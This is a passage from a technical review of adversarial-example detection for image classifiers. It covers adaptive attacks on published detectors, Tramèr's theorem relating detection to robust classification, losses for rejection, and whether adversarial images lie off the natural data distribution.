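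For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues first fooled the classifier into giving that label, then raised the score of that class's detector. They kept the best result across the classes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the share of images on which the defence held fell from 30% to 11%. When the detectors worked as a classifier on their own, it fell from 55% to 37%.

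Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered these figures by only one more point. Given this result and the defence's simplicity, the evaluators concluded that a better attack was unlikely to do much more damage. The method therefore has some robustness, though less than its designers measured, and 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. The evaluators suspected that the attack used in training was also too weak.

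### When the two gradients conflict

These attacks were all tailored to one defence. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for a method that would work on more detectors with little change. Most earlier attacks had minimised a weighted sum:

ℓ(x′) + λ · s(x′)

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the target label and s is the detector's anomaly score. The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too large, the image gets a very low anomaly score but is still classified correctly. If it is too small, the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence, but the detector rejects the image. Either way, the attack uses part of its limited distortion on a condition it has already met, which Bryniarski and colleagues called perturbation waste. The best λ may also change during the search,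 in which case no single value works throughout.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops λ. At each step, it attacks the classifier if the label is not yet the target and the detector otherwise, much like Yin and colleagues' rule.

This rule can fail because the classifier's and detector's gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that fools the classifier then makes the image look more anomalous, and the next step, against the detector, restores the correct label. The search can go back and forth without ever finding an image that fools the classifier and evades the detector.

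The second remedy removes the conflicting part of each step. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and b the gradient of the detector's score. When the attack needs to change the label, it replaces a with

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b

This is the component of a perpendicular to b. A small step in this direction changes the classifier's loss but leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. When the label is already wrong, the attack swaps the roles of a and b. The paper's formula, read in the usual notation, projects onto the wrong gradient, but the intended projection is clear from the text.

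Suppose an image has only two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is a = (2, 1), and the gradient of the detector's score is b = (−1, 0). An ordinary step along −a lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's score, because −a·b = 2. The projection of a onto b is (2, 0), and subtracting it from a leaves (0, 1). A step along (0, −1) still lowers the classifier's loss, though more slowly, and doesn't change the detector's score. If a and b were exactly opposite, the subtraction would leave zero and the attack couldn't make progress. With thousands of pixels, there is nearly always some direction that lowers one without changing the other.

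### Four more detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier with deliberate weaknesses, or trapdoors. An attack that follows the gradient should find a trapdoor first, and the detector rejects images whose activations resemble the trapdoor's known pattern.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
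- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a similar network that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. It assumes that the two will disagree more about adversarial images.
- The fourth comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It records how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, since an attack disturbs these patterns.

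They tested the first three on CIFAR-10 with the designers' own trained models. They rebuilt the steganalysis detector for ImageNet, replaced its final stage with a small neural network, and used a smooth approximation for a step that rounds pixel differences. The steganalysis result is therefore stronger evidence against the image statistics than against the exact published system.

Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of attacks that produced this label and got past the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%. The two limits are the largest allowed change per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1; 0.031 is about 8 steps out of 255.

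| Detector | Original tests | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83.0% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (rebuilt) | 3% | 98.8% | – | 100% |

At the larger limit, the orthogonal attack often succeeded even when the detector was allowed to reject half of all natural images. Its success rate was 92% against the honeypot, 71.8% against DLA, 98.4% against SID and 62% against steganalysis. The paper's text gives over 99.9% for the honeypot, which disagrees with its table. The designers of the honeypot and DLA confirmed that the adversarial images evaded detection.

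Bryniarski and colleagues report AUCs below 50% for the detectors, which means the detectors tended to rate adversarial images as more natural than natural ones. The AUC for steganalysis was almost exactly 50%, because the attack could seldom lower an image's score below the original's.

The projection did not always improve the attack. Against DLA at the smaller limit, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one. A designer who ran only the orthogonal attack could have reported that DLA withstood it 63% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying the orthogonal attack blindly to new defences.

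Tramèr and colleagues had already argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Even AutoAttack, a leading automated set of attacks on classifiers, only partly succeeded against two defences that the team broke completely by hand. It also can't be applied directly to systems with a separate detector.

### Training the detector against attacks

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector against an iterative attack, as Metzen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues had done.

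A detector trained against an attack can learn only from the images that the attack finds. Yin and colleagues' detectors kept part of their robustness after such training, but the logit detector that Hosseini and colleagues trained for 25 rounds kept almost none.

### Fifty-one image features

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, returned to measuring the image itself, without using the classifier at all. Their detector describes each image by 51 numbers:

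- Nine describe its frequencies, such as the share of energy in fine detail, which adversarial changes tend to increase.
- Thirty-nine describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, including a 36-part histogram of the directions in which it changes.
- One measures the density of edges and another the strength of texture.
- The last uses MMD to measure how far the image lies from a reference set of natural ones.

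A small conventional classifier, with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, learns to tell natural images from adversarial ones using these numbers. Its accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% on the kinds of attack it had trained on, and 86.17% to 99.6% on others. The adversarial images came from FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks and from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection.

None of these attacks is designed to evade the detector, so the figures describe its performance against an oblivious attacker. The false positive rate also can't be determined from accuracy alone. If half the test images were natural, a detector with 86.17% accuracy could have rejected anywhere from none to 27.7% of the natural images.

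FeatureLens uses only the pixels, so matching the classifier's features would not automatically defeat it. But an attacker could add a penalty for unusual frequencies or edges to the objective. If the detector has no useful gradient, for instance because it uses decision trees, the attacker could train a neural network to imitate it. An attack through a smooth approximation defeated the steganalysis detector, which also relied on hand-built pixel statistics. A similar attack on FeatureLens is therefore plausible, but only an experiment could show how much distortion it would need.

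### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, study models such as CLIP, which place images and text in a common space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class and picking the most similar. Their detector compares the same image with a fixed set of general descriptions in seven categories and checks the similarities for an unusual pattern.

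Part of the pattern is whether related descriptions get similar responses. The detector links each description to those with the closest meaning and adds up the squared differences across the links:

E(x) = Σ A_ij · (s_i − s_j)², over all linked pairs i, j

Here s_i is the image's similarity to description i, and A_ij is the strength of the link. If the similarities to "a boat" and "a ship" are 0.28 and 0.27 and the link has strength 1, the pair adds 0.0001. If they are 0.28 and 0.18, it adds 0.01. Other features measure how the similarities are distributed over the categories, how far they are from those of natural training images, and how they change when the image is transformed slightly. A small network combines all the features into one score.

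Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three datasets, including CIFAR-10, and three versions of the image network. The attacks included PGD, C&W, AutoAttack and a method that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. They report strong detection of attacks seen in training and substantial performance on others. In these tests, the attacker had full access to the vision-language model and aimed only to change its label. They also tested attacks designed with the detector in mind, which makes their evaluation stronger than many earlier ones. They describe the response pattern as a useful complementary signal, which is a weaker claim than robustness.

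Feature matching would be an informative test here. The model computes all the similarities from a single list of numbers that represents the image. If an attacker made this list match that of a natural image from another class, the similarities and any features that depend only on them would match too. The features that compare the image with its transformed versions might still differ, so the attacker would have to match the transformed versions as well. Tramèr and colleagues solved the same problem for random noise by averaging the objective over many draws of the noise.

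USAD, the batch test Zhou and colleagues proposed the same year, also withstood an adaptive attack by its designers. That is stronger evidence than FeatureLens's results against oblivious attacks, but it still comes from an attack the designers chose themselves. The noise test and the two-condition detector had also survived their designers' adaptive attacks, and both caught nothing once someone else chose the attack's objective.

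## Is detecting an adversarial image easier than classifying it correctly?

Researchers turned to detection because noticing that something is wrong with an image seemed easier than recovering its true class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that the difference in difficulty is limited. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to distortion ε can turn it into a classifier that withstands every attack up to ε/2. The classifier may take too long to run in practice, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

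### Robust risk with and without a reject option

The theorem uses a stricter measure of error than the average rates that most designers report. For a classifier f, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of natural images that an attacker can get mislabelled by changing them by at most ε:

R(f, ε) = E[ max 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ], over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here x is a natural image with true class y, d measures distance, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The image counts as an error if even one change succeeds. A natural image that f already mislabels also counts as an error, because x is within ε of itself.

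Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single function g, which returns either a class or ⊥, meaning "reject", and calls this combination a detector. Its robust risk with detection is

R_det(g, ε) = E[ max 1{g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥} ], over the same x̂

A detector succeeds on an image if it labels the unaltered version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered version is an error, so a detector can't get a good score by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

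### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. The new classifier labels an image x̂ in three steps:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a class, return that class.
2. If g rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

This classifier has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. To see why, suppose g succeeds on a natural image x and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂.

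- If g accepts x̂, the label is correct, because g never accepts an image within ε of x with a wrong label.
- If g rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x.
- The search may find some other accepted image x′ instead. It takes at most ε/2 to get from x to x̂ and at most ε/2 more to get from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to x′ is no longer than this route, so it is at most ε. The label of x′ is therefore correct too.

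The new classifier is also at least as accurate as g on natural images, since it copies every label that g gives them.

For example, suppose each input is a number, and the natural inputs are 0, in class A, and 10, in class B. The detector labels everything up to 1 as A and everything from 9 upwards as B, and rejects the numbers in between. It withstands changes of up to 8, because an attacker who starts from 0 can reach at most 8, which the detector rejects.

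The construction gives a classifier that withstands moves of up to 4. If the attacker moves 0 to 3.5, the detector rejects 3.5 and the classifier searches from −0.5 to 7.5. The only numbers the detector accepts in that range are those up to 1, which are labeled A, so the classifier returns A. If the attacker moves 0 to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both labels. No classifier could withstand moves of 5, because the number 5 could have come from either class. Detection is easier in this example only in that it tolerates changes about twice as large as classification does.

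Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct flipped bits. A simple code sends 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. Turning one valid word into the other takes three flips, so the receiver can detect one or two. After one flip, as in 001, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid word, 000. After two flips, the nearest valid word is the wrong one. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Natural images correspond to the valid words, and the amount of distortion corresponds to the number of flips.

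Because the theorem covers every possible detector, some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, earlier work proved that any classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with the same natural accuracy must have at least that risk at 2ε. (The paper gives ε/2, apparently by mistake, since its theorem relates a classifier at ε to a detector at 2ε.) Limits that depend on computing time don't transfer to detectors, because the classifier constructed in the theorem may be slow.

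### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse construction turns a classifier f that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. To label an image x̂, the detector searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that f labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns f's label for x̂.

Suppose f correctly classifies every image within ε/2 of a natural image x, and an attacker moves x by ε to x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so f labels it correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, f must give x̂ the same label as the midpoint, so the label of x̂ is also correct.

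Tramèr states this converse for any metric, but the proof requires a midpoint, which always exists under L2 and L-infinity but may not under L0. The three-bit code is a counterexample under L0. It can correct one flip, and so every error within distance 1.5, but no receiver can detect the three flips that turn 000 into 111.

The converse also has a drawback that the first construction avoids. The detector rejects every natural image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of natural images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an L-infinity distortion of 8/255. The converse would turn this classifier into a detector with a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 16/255.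 That detector would reject about 18% of natural images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

### Checking a claim against the best classifiers

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical CIFAR-10 defences. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255, and defence B, which can reject images, has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. In 2022, researchers would have doubted the claim for A, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached only about 79%. They had no such benchmark for B, even though the theorem implies that if a detector as good as B exists, so does a classifier as good as A.

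Classifiers have improved since then, although researchers mostly report CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The record is 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took an adversarially trained network and replaced any feature close to its average value with that average. This removes small variations that an attack could use. The gradient of this operation is zero near the average, which might stop gradient-based attacks from finding some adversarial examples. But *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% without this operation, by training a large network for longer on generated images.

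The record classifier is 75.28% accurate at 8/255 and 93.6% accurate on natural images, so its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two. The midpoint is 84.4%, but the true figure is probably a little higher, because the older classifier that Tramèr used lost accuracy slowly under small changes and faster under large ones. On this estimate, the claim for defence B would still exceed the best classifier, but by about 5 points instead of 11.

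### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to fourteen detectors. Besides familiar ones, such as those of Feinman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, they included detectors by Miller, Raghuram, Xu and Jha, each with colleagues, and one by Ma and Liu. When a paper did not report robust accuracy with detection, Tramèr estimated it from

R_det ≤ FPR + FNR + R

On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distortion of 4, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% and missed 19% of adversarial images (FNR). The classifier's error rate on natural images (R) was 5%. These rates add up to 44%, so the robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distortion of 2.

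The table compares each detector's implied robust accuracy with that of a leading classifier at half the distortion. Two of the detectors appear twice.

| Dataset | Detector | Distortion limit | Detector, at the limit | Classifier, at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
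| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
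| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the fourteen detectors imply a classifier more accurate than any that existed at the time, although none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. The other two, by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, imply lower accuracy than existing classifiers. Roth and colleagues' figure is probably lower because they tested their detector with an adaptive attack, since its results against ordinary PGD would have implied an accuracy well above 79%. The check can show that a claim is implausible but can't confirm that a detector works, and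 a later attack evaded Roth and colleagues' detector every time even though it had passed.

Tramèr describes the twelve implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art, which overstates the gap for Yu and colleagues (7% against 5%) and Feinman and colleagues (43% against 36%). However, the detectors' figures are minimums, because adding the three error rates can count the same image twice. A more serious problem is that many designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as approximate claims about all attacks. Ma and colleagues, for example, had not presented their detector as a finished defence.

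Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST result is implausible even without a comparison with other classifiers, because a distortion of 8.9 is often enough to turn an image of one digit into a real image of another.

Some of the comparisons are now out of date. Ma and Liu's ImageNet result implies a classifier with 68% accuracy at a distortion of 1/255, compared with 55% for the classifier in the table. The 68% no longer looks extraordinary, because Amini and colleagues have since reached 62.12% at 4/255. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result still looks extraordinary, because it implies 96% accuracy at 2/255, slightly more than the 95.76% that Wu and colleagues' robust classifier achieves on unaltered images.

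The check also works on newer detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds a detector to adversarially trained classifiers and attacks the whole system adaptively. The system reached 83.08% robust accuracy with a classifier that reached 55.88% on its own. A result like this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 83.08% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is roughly what the best one probably achieves today, so it wouldn't be implausible. The paper also reports 77.44% for a system whose classifier reached only 6.84% alone. Almost all of that robustness would have to come from the detector, which makes it a good target for an independent attack.

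### The missing computation

The theorem leaves open whether an efficient detector could exist without an equally robust classifier that anyone can run. The constructed classifier can't try every image within 4/255 of a typical CIFAR-10 image, because there are about 10²⁹³¹ of them. When the detector is a neural network, no known method reliably finds an image it accepts. Defence B could therefore work even if the classifier it implies could never be run in practice.

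Tramèr replies that such a classifier would still be surprising, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. Schmidt and colleagues had proved for a synthetic task that a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. Tramèr presumes that this is less useful than unlimited computation during training, and knows of no way to gain robustness from either.

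Later work makes it harder to separate the effects of data and computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and modelled how robustness depended on network size and on the number and quality of images. With high-quality images, the most efficient way to use more computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. They estimated that, even with unlimited data, matching human performance at 8/255 would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Computation in training therefore matters a great deal, but the study provides little evidence about the effect of computation at the moment of labelling.

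Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, they found that people did no better, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. A classifier is marked correct on such an image only if it returns the original label, which no longer fits. A detector can reject the image instead, an advantage that has nothing to do with computation.

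Extra computation after the input arrives can sometimes help a defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed generative tasks, in which an input has many valid answers. On these tasks, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. This weakens the general argument against slow defences, but the tasks were built for the proof, and the result doesn't extend to image classification.

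Gluch and colleagues proved that every classification task that can be learned with modest resources has either a defence that may flag inputs or an attack that works against all defenders whose computation is below roughly the square root of the attacker's. If the attack exists, these defenders mislabel many of its inputs and flag them about as often as natural ones. If the defence exists, its guarantee can be very weak. With one choice of constants, it allows the model to be wrong on a quarter of the attacker's inputs, or on more if the defence flags them at a rate that differs from the rate for natural inputs by just 0.00005.

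### Certified detectors

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, or certificate, that no change up to a given size can alter the label of a particular image. Rejecting every image without a certificate is a practical way to turn a robust classifier into a detector. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) trains networks for which such proofs are feasible, and its test flags every adversarial example made from the test set by changes within the size limit. It can also flag harmless images, because the proof may fail even when the classifier is robust. On MNIST, one of its networks has a test error of at most 5.8% under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.1.

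Certified results suit the comparison because no later attack can lower them. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the converse, this implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' efficient certified detector from 2021 reached 37% at that distortion. When both limits are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the detector has 32% at 16/255. Tramèr takes the close match as support for the claim that current methods can detect changes about twice as large as those under which they can still classify images correctly.

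However, two pairs of figures are weak evidence for a general rule. Tramèr also concedes that the main argument is weaker for certified defences, because unlimited computation helps there. Given enough time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the limit.

### What a rejection should cost

The robust risk with detection does not penalize rejecting an altered image, although an attacker may only want to disrupt the system. *ATRO* (2020) combines adversarial training with an older approach that gives each rejection a fixed penalty c, compared with 1 for a wrong label. If the chance of a wrong label is 30%, rejecting is better when c is below 0.3. With two classes, rejecting never helps if c is 0.5 or more, because guessing is wrong only half the time. If c is 0, the system can avoid any penalty by rejecting everything.

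*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) makes the loss for rejecting an image depend on how much the image was altered. Rejecting an image with a barely altered pixel is nearly as bad as rejecting a natural image, but rejecting a heavily altered one may be the right thing to do. For example, if the loss falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered image to 0 for one altered by 8 steps per colour value, rejecting an image altered by 2 steps has a loss of 0.75. The total robust loss assumes that the attacker causes either a wrong label or a high-loss rejection, whichever is worse for the defender. A detector that rejects almost all images close to each natural image can therefore have a low robust risk with detection but a high total robust loss.

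These losses are hard to train on directly, because a label is either right or wrong and small changes to the weights usually leave the loss unchanged. Designers instead minimise a smoother substitute and hope that this also minimises the real loss. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) studies which substitutes do so when there are two classes. Earlier work had shown that convex substitutes, the easiest kind to minimise, fail for linear classifiers under attack even without a reject option.

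Rejection might also help against attacks that differ from those used in training, a possibility Stutz, Hein and Schiele explored in 2020. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined rejection with transduction, in which the defender sees all the unlabelled test images, including any altered ones, before choosing a classifier. They used the converse from Tramèr's paper with a radius of ε/3. If the classifier is right everywhere within ε/3 of the point one third of the way from a natural image to its altered version, the detector either labels the altered image correctly or rejects it, by the same midpoint argument as before.

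In theory, if a classifier exists that is robust up to 2ε, transduction alone can handle attacks of size ε, and adding rejection raises this to 3ε. The training data required also grows much more slowly with classifier complexity than it does with rejection alone. However, the learner can't locate the one-third point, because it has only the altered image. It therefore has to search for a classifier that is robust over a wider area, and it may not find one.

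Palumbo and colleagues used the theory to design a practical defence and tested it with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for defences that learn from the test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy with rejection was 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cited. A year later, Amini and colleagues' classifier reached 75.28% at the same distortion without rejecting any images or seeing the test set in advance.

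## Are adversarial images really off the data distribution?

"Adversarial images lie off the data distribution" can mean three different things:

- The images that a particular attack produces differ, as a set, from natural images.
- A single rule can recognise every misclassified image near a natural one, without rejecting many natural images.
- Every misclassified image is improbable under the distribution that produced the natural data.

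An experiment with one attack can establish only the claim about that attack. A defender needs the claim about a single rule, because the attacker can change methods. The claim about probability would help a defender only if someone could reliably measure an image's probability.

### What a detection rate proves

Let P be the distribution of natural images and Q the distribution of one attack's outputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of images A:

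TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detector with a fixed threshold rejects some set of images A. Its true positive rate is then Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A), so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

The best version of Metzen and colleagues' detector that Carlini and Wagner could train flagged 81% of C&W images on CIFAR-10 and 28% of natural ones. Apart from sampling error, this proves that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.53, the difference between those rates. The MMD test had accepted 10,000 C&W images from the same dataset as natural, so it must have missed a real difference.

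An AUC similarly gives a lower bound on the distance. If the distance is δ, the ROC curve can't rise more than δ above the diagonal, so the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/2. Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 98.9% for C&W images on CIFAR-10, which implies a distance of at least 0.85.

These figures apply only to the attack that produced the images. If an attack also turned the top left pixel bright green, a detector that checks this pixel would be almost perfect, which would prove that the distance is close to 1. But the detector would miss the same images without the green pixel. There may be a set A that exposes each attack, but a defender has to choose one A before seeing the attack.

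### Rare errors need not be recognisable

If an attack always succeeds, the distance must be large no matter what the images look like. Assume each image has one true class, and let E be the set of all images the classifier mislabels. The attack's outputs are all in E, so Q(E) = 1. P(E) is the classifier's error rate on natural images, which was 8.5% for Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network. The distance is therefore at least Q(E) − P(E) = 1 − 0.085 = 0.915, well above the lower bound of 0.53 from the detector.

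This is a numerical version of Grosse and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples must differ statistically from natural data, and it also shows why the argument doesn't help a defender. The bound is based on rejecting every image in E, and to do that a detector must identify which labels are wrong. A person could do this by looking at the images, but a program that could do it would be close to a robust classifier.

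High test accuracy means that E as a whole has low probability, but this doesn't make its individual members recognisable. Similarly, only about one person in 365 has a birthday on 3 March, but you can't identify these people by their appearance.

### A Gaussian with 3,072 directions

Suppose that natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent directions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values. If xᵢ is the image's position along direction i, measured from the average, and sᵢ is the standard deviation there, the logarithm of the density is

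log p(x) = constant − ½ · Σᵢ (xᵢ / sᵢ)²

Each squared term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so half the sum has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of √1,536, or about 39. The log-densities of two ordinary images can easily differ by this much.

Suppose an attack moves every image by 0.1 in one direction. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01, the move is 10 standard deviations, and a test of that direction alone separates the altered images from natural ones almost perfectly. A test of the total density does much worse, because the log-density falls by 50 on average, which is only 1.3 times its standard deviation across natural images. With a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images, the density test catches about 36% of the altered ones.

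If the standard deviation in that direction is 1 instead, the same move is a tenth of a standard deviation. The log-density falls by 0.005 on average, and the total variation distance is 0.04, so no test could have a true positive rate more than 4 percentage points above its false positive rate.

An attacker can avoid directions in which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner did this on MNIST by restricting their attack to the first principal components, which left the blank border unchanged. But a move that shifts the distribution by only 0.04 can raise a classifier's error rate by at most 4 percentage points. To fool an accurate classifier on nearly every image, an attack has to choose a different move for each image, and the resulting difference in distribution may be visible only to someone who knows the correct labels.

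### Likelihoods from a generative model

The most direct evidence that adversarial images are improbable comes from *PixelDefend*, which used a generative model called PixelCNN to estimate the probability of an image. PixelCNN goes through the image row by row, predicts each colour value from the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities of the actual values. The usual unit is bits per dimension:

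BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0 bits per dimension. Each extra bit per dimension divides an image's probability by 2³⁰⁷².

To test a new image, *PixelDefend* ranks its probability under PixelCNN among those of the training images. If 49 of 9,999 training images are no more probable than the new one, the p-value is 50/10,000, or 0.005. Natural test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. Adversarial images altered by up to 8 steps out of 255 had much lower p-values. The difference was clearest for FGSM and the basic iterative method, and smaller but still noticeable for DeepFool and C&W. PixelCNN was trained only on natural images, with no information about the attacks or the classifier, so it can't have memorised the traces of particular attacks as some second networks had.

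Random noise of the same maximum size produced the same effect. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of 10,000 natural ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.97. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%, so making an image improbable is evidently not enough to fool a classifier.

The result for noise follows almost entirely from how the noise was made. Each colour value changes by a random whole number from −8 to 8, with all 17 equally likely. Ignoring clipping at the ends of the pixel scale, even a perfect model would need an average of about 4.1 bits (log₂ 17) per colour value to describe such an image. A high bit count may therefore reflect only how unpredictable the pixels are.

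*PixelDefend* argues that noise is harmless to neural networks because of a bias they share, and constructs a classifier without that bias. This classifier gives the usual label to images below 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label to all others. It would be about 90.6% accurate on natural images but only 11.0% on noisy ones. The example shows that good test accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on improbable images, but it doesn't explain why real classifiers withstand noise and fail on adversarial images when both are improbable.

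*PixelDefend* reported that an ordinary ResNet kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8 steps when each image was first "purified" by moving it towards higher probability. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced this to 9% at the same limit, and found that adding purification to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust. So the classifier can still be wrong about an image after purification has made it more probable. Purification is only approximate, though, and *PixelDefend* reported that its purified images remained less probable than natural ones.

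### Images that are too probable

A model's likelihood also doesn't reliably identify images from outside its training distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10 and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejects only low-likelihood images would accept the house numbers.

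In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at the centre, where the log-density is 1,536, or 39 standard deviations, above average. Almost no natural image lies near the centre, so an image can be unusual because its density is too high, as a nearly uniform grey picture might be. *PixelDefend* reports that PixelCNN detects changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it.

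Density also depends on how the image is represented. Suppose a brightness value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so 0.05 and 0.5 are equally dense. If a file stores the square of the value instead, the density for 0.05 becomes ten times the density for 0.5. The image hasn't changed, but a rule that rejects low densities could now give a different result. Total variation distance doesn't have this problem, because an invertible change of units doesn't change the probability of any set of images.

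### Errors on the manifold itself

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a synthetic dataset with a known distribution. It has two classes, each spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions. The spheres share a centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on.

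They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then moved points by gradient descent, returning each point to its own sphere after every step. Starting from points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

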